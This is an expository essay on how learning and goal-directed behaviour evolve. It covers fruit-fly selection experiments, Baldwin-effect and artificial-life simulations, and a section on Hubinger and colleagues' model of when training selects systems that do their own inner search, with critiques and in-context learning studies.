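Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, created something close to Stephens's favourable case in the laboratory. They set up eight experimental and eight control populations from 2,000 flies caught in Basel. In every generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes to lay eggs in, one of orange jelly and one of pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies offered to the experimental flies contained bitter quinine. The researchers then replaced both dishes with quinine-free jelly. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not contained quinine.

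The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for orange would have helped a fly's offspring in one generation and hurt them in the next. A fly that learnt which fruit had been bitter, and remembered it for several hours, would lay more eggs on the right fruit in either generation. The researchers bred the control flies from eggs on the same alternating fruits but never gave them quinine, so these flies had no cue. All the larvae grew up on the same cornmeal, which ruled out a preference carried over from their food.

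At the start, the quinine had no effect on where the flies laid later. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the correct fruit than the controls did. When Mery and Kawecki tested the experimental flies without quinine, their preferences did not differ from the controls', so no inborn preference had evolved. The researchers estimated that, by generation 23, better learning would give the experimental flies a 15% advantage in geometric-mean fitness over the controls, all else being equal.

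In later tests, the experimental flies learnt to avoid a fruit after a single 45-minute exposure to it with quinine. The controls needed 135 minutes for pineapple and 225 for orange, but with enough exposure they learnt just as well. After 225 minutes of exposure, the experimental flies still avoided the fruit three hours later, whereas the controls showed no detectable effect after two. A keener sense of taste can't explain the difference, since the experimental flies had strongly avoided quinine from the first generation, laying only about 2% of their eggs on the bitter jelly.

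The flies also avoided the right jelly when choosing between apple and tomato, which their ancestors had never met in the experiment. Selection had therefore improved their ability to learn which jelly to avoid because of quinine, rather than just their responses to two fruits, and had left their dislike of quinine unchanged. That resembles a fixed end with varying means, but it does not show whether the flies had learnt about the outcome itself. To test that, an experimenter would have to change how much they disliked quinine, as in outcome devaluation.

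Learning also improved without the alternation. In a separate experiment, Mery rewarded egg-laying on the same fruit in every generation, and the populations that could use quinine as a cue still became better at learning. This counts against the view that learning should evolve only in changing conditions, but it fits the cost-benefit formula. Untrained flies from the original stock laid only about 58% of their eggs on orange, so their initial fixed response was poor. Steady conditions make a very good fixed response possible, but selection has to produce it first, and learning can improve fitness in the meantime. Learning sped up the evolution of the inborn preference in some of Mery's populations and slowed it in others. These results are relevant to genetic assimilation, in which an inborn response replaces a learnt one.

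### What learning cost the flies

Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether this improvement came with a disadvantage for larvae, before the flies had laid eggs or learnt about a fruit. They used five of the populations selected for learning and five of the controls. In each vial, they put ten eggs from one population with ten from a standard laboratory strain, whose white eyes made the survivors easy to count. The vials contained 125, 50 or 25 milligrams of dead yeast as food.

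With 125 milligrams of food, the two kinds of population competed equally well. With less food, larvae from the learning populations did significantly worse than the controls. Inbreeding could have produced the same result, because an accident with insecticide had temporarily shrunk some populations. To check, Mery and Kawecki crossed the learning populations with each other and the control populations with each other. This should have removed most effects of inbreeding, but the difference remained. They could not completely rule out that harmful genes had spread because they happened to lie close to the genes for better learning, but they thought this unlikely in stock bred from so many wild flies.

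On this evidence, c depends on how the animal lives. The ability to learn did no measurable harm to well-fed larvae, but it reduced the survival of hungry ones. Using the ability also had harmful effects. When Mery gave flies a learning task every day, they laid fewer eggs than similar flies with nothing to learn, and their learning got worse. He suggests that very frequent change within a lifetime might therefore select against learning.

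Better learning may come with a shorter lifespan as well as weaker competition between larvae. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies that had evolved a long lifespan learnt almost 40% less well than ordinary flies early in life, although the difference disappeared with age. They think the trade-off works in both directions. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason why flies have not already evolved better learning. This is plausible because flies in his experiment with Mery evolved markedly better learning within about 15 generations. Wild flies presumably already had the genetic variation for it, but some disadvantage kept it from spreading.

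### When experience is worth following

In Mery and Kawecki's first experiment, the quinine always marked the wrong fruit. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, examined what happens when the best action and the value of experience vary separately. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the doctoral thesis from the same research, describes the two variables as the reliability of experience (how well what a fly has learnt indicates the best action) and the fixity of the best action (how far the same action stays best). They correspond roughly to q and p in the cost-benefit formula. If learning carried no fitness penalty, it should evolve where reliability exceeds fixity. Because it does carry one, reliability has to exceed fixity by some margin.

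Dunlap-Lehtilä found that, after 30 generations of selection under different combinations of how fixed the best action was and how reliable experience was, the interaction between the two determined where learning evolved. Neither variable alone was enough to predict the result. This is better evidence for the formula than a comparison between a steady environment and a changing one, because "change" can mean that the best action has become less fixed, which favours learning, or that experience has become less reliable, which makes learning useless.

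A second experiment in the thesis varied the reliability of smells and colours independently. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learnt better about smells than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the reverse. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) treat such differences as prepared learning, a readiness to learn from some experiences more than others. Mery and Kawecki's flies could apply their improved learning to new fruits, but Dunlap-Lehtilä's result suggests that such learning is not fully general, because selection improves learning about cues that have been reliable and need not improve learning about other cues as much.

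All these experiments used one species and simple choices. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that field evidence is harder to interpret, because comparing wild species means guessing how their environments varied in the past. The laboratory results are also difficult to follow up. According to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page about Dunlap's laboratory, the researchers lost their evolved populations when the pandemic closed the building.

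### Random change in a simulated world

Computer simulations let researchers run the same selection process with and without random changes in the environment. In *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*, Lakhman and Burtsev (2012) evolved populations of 250 simulated agents for 5,000 generations. Each agent's world consisted of eight switches. The agent could flip one switch per step and earned rewards for flipping particular switches in particular orders. After an agent collected a reward, that reward took 30 steps to recover its full value. In some runs, the switches also flipped by themselves about 17 times in an agent's life of 250 steps.

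Agents that evolved with these random flips earned more reward than agents that evolved without them, and they usually had a wider range of behaviour. Lakhman and Burtsev attribute this to selection for agents that can reach rewards from many starting points, since a sudden change can leave an agent in an unfamiliar state. Reaching rewards from many starting points is half of the definition of goal-directed behaviour. But the flips may also have helped agents directly by moving them on to new rewards, and Lakhman and Burtsev don't report testing both groups under the same conditions. They also say, without giving the data, that performance fell sharply when the flips became too frequent.

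The networks did not learn during their lives, since their connections stayed fixed from birth. But signals circulating inside them acted as short-term memory, and some agents responded differently to the same arrangement of switches depending on at least four earlier states. One agent alternated between two rounds of flips, which let the rewards from one round recover while it completed the other. The need to let rewards recover may explain this behaviour better than the random flips do, because even a perfectly predictable world can require different actions at different times.

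## Why an optimiser may leave part of the search to the system it selects

An outer optimiser can find good behaviour in advance, by tuning a system's responses before the system meets any situation. It can also select a system that does some of the searching itself when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of how the balance between the two depends on how varied the situations are.

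### Dividing a budget

The model measures optimisation in bits. Picking one route out of 1,024, for example, takes ten bits. It is less obvious how to count the bits that gradient descent supplies. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the blog version of the argument, suggested measuring how rare the result is. If only one in 1,024 possible settings of the weights gives a loss as low as the trained network's, training has supplied ten bits by this measure.

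Suppose that the outer optimiser has a budget of P bits, and that there are N kinds of situation, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Let x be the number of bits of search that the selected system does in whatever situation it is in. Let f(x) be the number of bits the outer optimiser needs to produce a system capable of that much search. This leaves P − f(x) bits for tuning responses directly. Tuning for one situation doesn't help in another, so each situation gets only 1/N of those bits. The system's own search escapes this division, because the system searches afresh each time and directs all of its effort at the situation in front of it. The total for each situation is

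(P − f(x))/N + x

where f(x) cannot exceed P. Natural selection and gradient descent don't deliberately choose x, of course. The model assumes that they end up with the value that makes the total largest.

One more bit of search adds 1 to the total. Producing it takes about f′(x) bits away from tuning, which lowers the total by f′(x)/N. If each further bit of search is harder to produce than the last, the best x is therefore the one at which

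f′(x) = N

As N grows, more search becomes worthwhile. If P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², then f′(x) = 2x and the best x is N/2, as long as the budget allows it.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Total with search | Total from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

With two kinds of situation, the gain from search is negligible. With 100, the condition gives x = 50, but producing that much search would take 2,500 bits. The 1,000-bit budget caps x at √1,000, or about 31.6, and reaching that cap leaves no bits for tuning. Search slows the fall in the totals as the kinds of situation multiply, but doesn't prevent it.

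The result also depends on the shape of f. Suppose that a system needs 400 bits of machinery before it can search at all, so that f(x) = 400 + x² for any x above zero. With 20 kinds of situation, the best searching system now scores only 35, compared with 50 from tuning alone. Search does better only when there are more than 40 kinds. An outer optimiser that works by small improvements may also be unable to get past the initial 400-bit requirement.

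### When situations overlap

Few real situations require completely different behaviour. Another commenter on the blog version gave the example of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. Overlap is easy to add to the model. If a share s of all tuning helps in every situation, the total becomes

(P − f(x)) · (s + (1 − s)/N) + x

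With 100 kinds of situation and an overlap of 10%, the best x drops from 31.6 to about 4.6, and the total is 111.3, barely more than the 109 from tuning alone. At this overlap, the best x never exceeds 5, however many kinds of situation there are. So a modest overlap removes most of the advantage that variety gives to search.

The model also assumes that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by arguing that search is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere, although they accept that its cost will vary somewhat. A critic in the comments replied that efficient search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path is easy in a network of one-way links without loops but hard in networks generally. The outer optimiser would have to build such knowledge into the searcher. If f grew in proportion to N, say as Nx²/20, the best x would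 be 10 for every N the budget could cover, so greater variety would no longer favour more search.

Whether f stays about the same or rises with N depends on what N counts. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that the heuristics (rules of thumb) that make search efficient usually depend on the environment but not on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with planning a drive between almost any two towns, but not with moderating an online debate. So f should stay about the same if N counts destinations on one road map, because a searcher can reuse its heuristics, but should rise if N counts environments with different structures. The model is therefore more convincing for many goals in one environment than for many environments.

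Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at different levels. The maze with ten junctions, for example, has 1,024 layouts but only two kinds of junction. The walker that looks at each junction does ten bits of work without comparing routes. The variable x therefore includes work done by conditional rules and feedback as well as by inner search. The model supports leaving decisions until the situation arises, and inner search is only one way to do that. It can also take a lot of computation. Selecting one plan by 31.6 bits of brute-force search would mean examining over three billion plans in every situation. The formula doesn't account for this computation, though Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that limited computing power sets a maximum for x.

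### Memorising tasks or learning a rule

Experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, test a related prediction that training on more varied tasks favours a general procedure over stored answers. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), networks saw examples generated by an unknown linear rule and had to predict the next value. They could handle new rules only if they had trained on more than about 2,900. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that this transition also occurs when the training tasks have a structure of their own.

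Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In one of their tasks, a network reads a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next ball. It can store the contents of every urn used in training and work out which one the balls are probably coming from. Or it can count the balls drawn so far, which is simpler and works for any urn, but predicts the training urns less well. In simplified form, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is

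log odds of memorising = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here t is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex memorising is, adjusted for how heavily the network penalises complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each strategy with ordinary file-compression programs. After they fitted γ, α and the adjustment to the networks' behaviour, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very closely.

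At the start of training t is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network uses the general rule. With longer training, the better fit of memorising can outweigh its complexity, and the network often returns to stored answers. Adding urns delays this return more than proportionally, and wider networks memorise more readily. So these networks favour simple solutions, but enough training data can override the preference. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead proposes a critical diversity, about 7,000 in its experiments, above which a network never returns to memorising.

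The cause may be speed of learning rather than compactness, according to Nguyen and Reddy (2024) in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Their network saw a series of labelled items, then one of them again, and had to supply its label. It could memorise the label of every item in the training set, or copy the label from earlier in the series. It switched from memorising to copying when the training set reached about 10,000 items, although the part that memorised could hold at least 50,000 when trained separately. Nguyen and Reddy conclude that the two abilities develop almost independently and that the faster one dominates because it leaves little error for the other to correct. The time needed to memorise grew as roughly the 0.7 power of the number of items, so a larger set gave copying time to develop first. From this they predicted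 that the switching point would rise with the length of the series to the power 1.43, and they measured 1.41.

That is good evidence that a network can acquire a general procedure simply because it learns the procedure faster. But counting balls and copying labels don't involve comparing plans, so none of these results shows that varied tasks produce inner search.

### Search as compressed behaviour

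Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't require variety, pointing out that a search can be a compressed version of complicated behaviour. Suppose a system is trained on a single maze, which it receives as input, and has to output a route to the exit. If the route passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each, a stored list of turns takes up to 10,000 bits. A search program that explores passages, marks where it has been and backs out of dead ends might take 2,000 bits, and it needn't get longer as the maze grows. An outer optimiser with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions would select the search program, which could also solve mazes that weren't used in training. This works only if the right answers have some structure. Hubinger and colleagues note that a classifier trained on random noise would be unlikely to benefit.

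The argument depends on training favouring short descriptions, and johnswentworth gives a reason based on volume to think it does. If a behaviour depends on fewer of a network's parameters, the others are free to vary, so more settings of the network produce that behaviour and training is more likely to find one of them. In a network of 1,000 on-off switches, for example, a behaviour that fixes 100 switches has 2⁹⁰⁰ settings, which is 2¹⁰⁰ times as many as a behaviour that fixes 200.

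Ivan Vendrov disputed the compression argument in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. His main objection is that description length ignores running time. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. The program is very short, but it would need about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten cards. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation whose size engineers have already fixed, and it keeps whatever gives the best approximate answer within that size, rather than the shortest program. Comparing candidates uses time and memory that the network could have used to run better heuristics.

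Vendrov thinks gradient descent favours small weights rather than short descriptions. Engineers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, called weight decay. A network with a low sum can still need a long description. A thousand weights of 0.01 with randomly chosen signs have a sum of squares of 0.1, but recording the signs alone takes 1,000 bits, while a single weight of 10 has a sum of 100 and takes a few characters to write down.

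Weight decay can also favour either memorisation or a general algorithm. Vendrov cites a case in which it gradually replaced memorising with a general algorithm. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, however, a heavier penalty on the part of the network that copied labels made the network slowly lose the general procedure as it memorised the training set. The outcome seems to depend on which solution needs smaller weights where the penalty applies, and that may not be the shorter one.

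Lucius Bushnaq, commenting under johnswentworth's post, tried to reconnect the two ideas. He reported calculations suggesting that a solution occupies a broader region of parameter space if the network uses fewer and smaller independent features, and he expected a penalty on large weights to favour such solutions. He thought this looked like a measure of complexity, but was not sure it matched description length. Vendrov said a rough equivalence would bear directly on his own objection. He remained sceptical of the volume argument because it seemed to imply that engineers could shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, and he thought they could only about halve it without a dramatic loss of performance. Bushnaq answered that half is already a great deal of freedom, and that the freedom may lie in combinations of weights, so deleting individual weights would not remove it. He had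 only outlined the mathematics, so it would be premature to treat small weights as a substitute for short programs.

### Search that compares few plans

The objection about running time applies most strongly to brute-force search. Johnswentworth argues that efficient search rarely compares many complete plans. Someone who needs to go shopping first finds a free hour in a busy calendar, then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. Temporarily ignoring most of the constraints gives them an easier problem, and its answer narrows down the full one. Similarly, if we ignore the walls of a maze, we can use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose which passages to try first. A single method for producing heuristics can therefore serve many problems, which makes it both compact and quick.

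A search procedure can also call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can use the same procedure to look for a route to Sacramento. Johnswentworth thinks this favours a procedure that accepts any destination. Vendrov found the point about heuristics strong and became substantially more inclined to expect inner search of this kind, but he still rejected the original compression argument. He had already made an exception for randomised mazes and other tasks with few regularities, where there are no shortcuts, so search is at little disadvantage.

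A game proposed in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* is an extreme case. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string. After each turn, a hash function scrambles the string so thoroughly that similar strings give unrelated results. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. There seems to be no rule of thumb for a good move, so a player has to try out the possible continuations. The game was a reply to a critic who thought that a large enough set of heuristics could reach any level of performance. The critic accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not say exactly which tasks those were.

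Chess is a more realistic test. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero combines a trained network with a tree search that its designers built in. One of Hubinger's co-authors believed that the network without the tree search played at about International Master level, which is very strong but not superhuman. Heuristics are evidently enough for strong chess, and search improves on them. But this comparison doesn't clearly separate heuristics from search, because the same co-author suspected that the network already did some searching internally.

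In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis made a different case for search. He argued that agents in the real world regularly meet problems for which they could not have stored a response, and that if failure is fatal, selection directly favours general problem-solving. This argument doesn't require a preference for short programs, but it does require new situations that existing rules don't cover, so it again depends on how much overlap there is.

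### Limits on length, time and working memory

Suppose that a system has to solve 1,000 known mazes, each with 100 junctions on the route. A table of routes takes 100,000 bits, and using it takes 100 look-ups per maze. A maze-solver that searches for each route takes only 2,000 bits but may need several thousand steps per maze. The table is too long if the description is limited to 10,000 bits, and the solver is too slow if it is limited to 500 steps per maze. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour inner search, and a penalty on running time to favour heuristics that the outer optimiser has worked out in advance.

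A further conjecture, which its proposers call speculative, is that neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers is ever an inner optimiser. A circuit has no loops, so each repeated step of a search needs its own components. A search that can be written as a short program may therefore need a very large circuit.

A limit on working memory has a different effect from a limit on description length. The maze-solver's instructions are short, but it has to remember which passages it has explored. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a network that can save intermediate results is more likely to develop inner search, because it can spread a calculation over many steps. Vendrov similarly thought that johnswentworth's argument that search can call on itself applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in. A transformer has a fixed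 number of layers for each pass. But a language model that writes out its reasoning takes that text as input on every later pass, so the depth of one pass doesn't limit the whole calculation.

Hubinger and colleagues say that if training uses vastly more computation than running the system does, it is generally better for the outer optimiser to do most of the optimisation. A response that the system needs constantly is also worth storing, because working it out once in training uses less computation than working it out a million times afterwards.

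### The genome as a bottleneck

Natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. A genome of ten million bits, for example, would have only a hundredth of a bit for each connection in a brain with a billion connections, so it would have to encode general rules instead of listing every connection. A long inborn list of responses would not fit either, which gives an advantage to a compact procedure for working out what to do.

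Gradient descent sets each weight of a network directly and separately. Vendrov accepts that the genome puts pressure on evolution to find short descriptions, but he sees no comparable pressure in current training. If he is right, human planning is weaker evidence about trained networks than it first appears, because human planning may depend on a pressure that those networks lack.

But the bottleneck doesn't specifically favour search. A simple reflex also has a short description, and so does a learning rule that fills a brain with stored habits. Speed matters to animals too, as the knee reflex shows. So the bottleneck helps explain why evolution favours compact ways of generating behaviour, but not why some of them involve planning. One commenter on Vendrov's post thought he overestimated the bottleneck and that humans search mainly because search is so useful. Vendrov replied that human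 success owes more to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a massive scale.

Engineers could introduce a similar bottleneck into machine learning. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that designs network architectures and has to use one policy for many problems. Vendrov suggests that limited bandwidth could have the same effect if training were spread over very many separate machines.

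## How small improvements lead from reflexes to goals

A mechanism that would score well may still be unreachable. Natural selection and gradient descent both proceed by small changes, so they can reach a complicated mechanism only if unfinished versions of it already improve the score. The 23-letter phrase that opens the combination lock was reachable because each correct letter counted on its own. If the lock gave no feedback until all 23 letters were right, there would be no partial progress to retain, and cumulative selection would do no better than random spinning. A gradient wouldn't help either, because the score's derivatives would be zero almost everywhere.

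Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) demonstrated this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Populations often evolved complex logic functions, which need many instructions to work together, by building on simpler functions that also brought an advantage. When the researchers rewarded only the most complex function, none of 50 populations evolved it. No particular intermediate stage was essential, however. The first programs to perform a complex function always differed from their parents by only one or two mutations.

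### Twenty connections and one right answer

Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) describes a simulation in which a partly correct design has no advantage over a wholly wrong one unless the organism can learn. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. Suppose first that a gene has only two forms, 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations, about one in a million, makes the network useful, and by convention it is all 1s. An organism with 19 correct genes has no more offspring than one with none, so selection can't favour any organism over another until one gets all 20 right by chance.

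Hinton and Nowlan added a third form, ?, which makes the connection a switch. The organism sets its switches at random, checks whether the network works, and tries again if it doesn't. If a trial succeeds, the organism keeps those settings for life. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, a later reworking of the simulation, gives the score as

F = 1 + 19 · (1,000 − i)/1,000

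where i is the number of trials the organism uses, up to a limit of 1,000. An organism born with the right network needs no trials and scores 20. One that never finds it scores 1. Every organism with a 0 scores 1, because learning can't change a 0.

Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. All 1,000 organisms run their trials. In the first generation, half of their genes are ?s, a quarter are 1s and a quarter are 0s.
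2. The program picks parents at random, with higher scores giving better chances.
3. Each child combines stretches of genes from two parents. There is no mutation, and children don't inherit the switch settings that their parents found.

Harvey calculated the average score of organisms that have no 0s:

| Number of ?s | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
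| 8 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 0 | 20 |

Without learning, the score would stay at 1 until the last gene was right and then jump to 20. Learning turns this isolated peak into a slope, because every ? that becomes a 1 halves the number of combinations left to try, so the organism tends to find the right one sooner. The slope exists only for organisms whose inborn settings contain no mistakes. An organism with nineteen 1s and one 0 scores 1, while one with a ? in place of the 0 averages 19.96.

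Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation and divided it into phases. At first the mix of genes hardly changes, even though an occasional organism succeeds. Only about three of the 1,000 founders have no 0s, so a successful organism nearly always mates with one that has several, and most of its children fail. Once two successful organisms mate, their children have no 0s either, and within a few generations the 0s disappear. Harvey found that within ten generations of the first successful organism's appearance, half or more of the population's genes typically came from it. In the next phase, 1s replace many of the ?s and the average score rises steeply.

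Hinton and Nowlan never saw the right combination of genes appear in their runs without learning. They also argued that mating would soon have broken it up, since an organism with all the right genes would have had, on average, fewer than one child that also had them all. Keeping the combination may be less of a problem than finding it. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) notes that when more than about 40% of the starting genes are correct, a population without learning has a fair chance of producing the right combination, which then takes over quickly in spite of mating.

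Learning reduces the number of organisms needed in this simulation, but not the number of trials. Twenty generations contain only 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so combinations, but those organisms may run up to 20 million trials. The advantage therefore depends on a trial taking much less time or energy than producing a new organism. Hinton and Nowlan make this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for an animal that can try a new movement in seconds.

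Cooperation can also create a slope. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) replaced the ?s with teamwork. Organisms with only 1s and 0s met at random in groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had a 1. The average number of 1s rose quickly from six to 16, then slowly towards 20, since a group whose members have 16 each already succeeds 97% of the time. In both simulations, a partial set of genes becomes valuable because learning or other group members supply the rest. Houghton adds that neither learning nor cooperation could make a small fraction of an eye valuable.

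### How learnt settings become inborn

The idea that learning can guide evolution in this way, without anything learnt passing into the genes, is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. It has two steps: learning lets selection find the right combination, and then genetic assimilation replaces learnt settings with inborn ones. The simulation supports the first step more clearly than the second.

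Assimilation was incomplete in Hinton and Nowlan's runs. They explained that many ?s remained because a few trials are almost always enough to set the last few switches, so there is little pressure to replace the ?s. Belew calculated that in a population whose members all have six ?s, an organism with five can expect only about 3% more offspring. Harvey found that chance then decides much of the outcome, because the first successful organism spreads its own accidental pattern of 1s and ?s, which random fluctuations then alter. In 19 of his 20 runs, after 500 generations, every organism had a ? at the same position in at least one place on the genome. Without mutation, a 1 could never return at that position.

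Fontanari and Santos therefore object that the original runs showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, which isn't surprising. To test assimilation, they ran the simulation many times and counted how often all 20 genes became 1s throughout the population. This happened in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. Extrapolating from runs that started with more 1s, they estimated the chance without learning at about one in ten million. By that estimate, learning made a fully inborn solution more than a million times as likely to evolve, though most runs still ended with some learning left.

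More learning can lead to less assimilation. In Fontanari and Santos's runs, the chance of a fully inborn solution was highest with a limit of about 256 trials and fell when organisms had more. When learning is easy, the remaining ?s, the settings left to learning, hardly lower the score. Assimilation therefore depends on how much organisms lose by having to learn, which in this simulation is the time spent on trials. The starting mix also matters. When ?s were rare at the outset, learning reduced the chance of a fully inborn solution. The right answer also has to stay the same for many generations. Hinton and Nowlan distinguish their effect, which applies to predictable parts of the environment, from the usual argument that animals learn because the world is unpredictable.

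Researchers disagree about how often such problems occur in nature. Fontanari and Santos doubt that any organ is useless until it is complete. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the effect is of little interest to biologists who think evolution usually has a gradual slope to climb anyway. But they add that evolution's success doesn't prove the slopes would exist without learning, since learning may have created some of them.

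Assimilation moves behaviour from goals towards reflexes. An organism that once had to search for the right network ends up being born with it, and Hinton and Nowlan suggest that some inborn traits may have begun as behavioural goals of an animal's ancestors. But the goal is built into their simulation. Its organisms can recognise the right network as soon as they find it, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this ability has to come before the Baldwin effect. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. In their artificial world, populations that both evolved and learnt survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one of the two. Their design included an evolving network intended to produce the organism's goals, so selection could shape what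 counted as success as well as the means of achieving it.

### Hunger as a switch between reflexes

Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev (2001), in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, studied the opposite direction, from reflexes towards goals. Their simulated world is a row of 900 cells. Patches of grass appear in random cells and last for 20 time steps. Each agent occupies one cell and can see only that cell and the cells on either side. At each step it can rest, eat, move left or right, jump several cells in a random direction, or try to mate with a neighbour on its left or right. An agent that runs out of energy dies and one that mates successfully leaves a child, so selection happens without a separate score.

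If an agent uses one unit of energy to rest for a step, it uses two to eat, four to move, and 20 to jump or try to mate. A patch of grass supplies 200 units, and a birth takes 1,000 from the parents.

Two internal signals tell the agent how much energy it has:

hunger = max((R₀ − R)/R₀, 0)

readiness to mate = min(R/R₁, 1)

Here R is the agent's energy, R₀ is an "optimal" reserve of 10,000 units, and R₁ is half of that. An agent with 2,000 units has a hunger of 0.8 and a readiness of 0.4. With 9,000 units, its hunger is 0.1 and its readiness is 1.

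Besides these two signals, the agent receives seven inputs from outside: whether there is grass in each of the three cells, whether there is an agent on either side, and how ready each of those neighbours is to mate. All nine inputs connect to all seven actions, which makes 63 weights, and the agent performs the action with the strongest output. Agents do not learn during their lives. A child takes each weight at random from one parent or the other, plus or minus a mutation of at most 0.05.

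The 200 founders all had the same weights, which gave them three instincts: to eat grass or move towards it, to try to mate with any neighbour, and to jump if they had neighbours on both sides. The weights from the hunger and readiness signals were zero, so at the start these signals did not affect the founders' behaviour. In a second series of simulations, the researchers suppressed the signals throughout.

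The results depended on how much grass grew:

| Chance of new grass per cell and step | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Survived | Died out |
| 1 in 20 | Survived, larger population | Survived, smaller population |

At the lowest food level, the world supplied about 90 units of energy per step, less than half of what the 200 founders would have used at rest, so no set of weights could have kept them all alive. Internal signals determined whether the population survived only at the middle level, where there was enough food for agents that used it carefully.

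Burtsev and colleagues found that evolved agents without signals followed three rules: eat or approach grass, try to mate with a neighbour, and rest if there is nothing in view. The founders already had the first two as instincts, and the third had evolved. Agents with signals had the same three rules, but evolution had connected the signals to these reflexes so that an agent's energy determined which ones operated. When energy was low, the hunger signal was strong and the readiness signal weak, and the agents fed and rested but did not mate. When energy was high, they mostly mated and rested, and fed occasionally.

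This gating is useful because an agent without signals tries to mate even when it is starving, and the attempt uses energy whether or not a birth follows. The gating also seems easy to reach in small steps. A weak connection from hunger to mating might block mating only on the verge of starvation, and a stronger one would block it earlier, so each increase could save some energy. Burtsev and colleagues don't report the order in which the weights changed, so this path is plausible but untested.

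They call the resulting behaviour purposeful, and in one respect it is, since an agent in the same surroundings acts differently depending on what it needs. Similarly, rats in devaluation experiments press a lever less for food they no longer want. The behaviour is also slightly steerable, because changing one internal quantity switches an agent between feeding and mating. But a hungry agent with no grass in view rests instead of looking for food, and it has no second way of getting any. On the ladder of mechanisms, the agents have moved from conditional rules to conditional rules controlled by feedback. This supports the feedback claim, but only weakly supports the many-goals claim.

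The designers also supplied both signals, the instincts and the target reserve from which the program calculates hunger, so selection only had to find useful strengths for existing connections. The comparison also removes more than an agent's sense of its own needs, because suppressing readiness to mate presumably deprived agents of information about whether their neighbours were ready. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from not approaching unwilling partners. Burtsev and colleagues show example runs without saying how many there were, so their result demonstrates that selection can build this kind of gating, but not how reliably it does so.

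### Adding memory in small steps

Hunger reflects an agent's present state, but acting on what happened earlier requires memory. Lakhman and Burtsev's simulated agents, which flip eight switches for rewards, evolved memory from networks with a single neuron between their inputs and outputs. The networks grew mainly by duplication. A new neuron copies the incoming connections of an old one, and the program halves the outgoing weights of both, so that together they do exactly what the old one did. The extra neuron therefore does no immediate harm, and later mutations can give it a different function. One successful network ended up with 15 neurons between its inputs and outputs, and 611 connections.

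Behaviour also evolved in small steps. Most agents first moved into a repeating cycle of actions and stayed there. New cycles usually extended old ones or combined two of them. After one cycle had become dominant in the population, evolution increased the number of starting states from which agents could enter it. Agents can therefore gradually evolve to reach the same end from different starting points.

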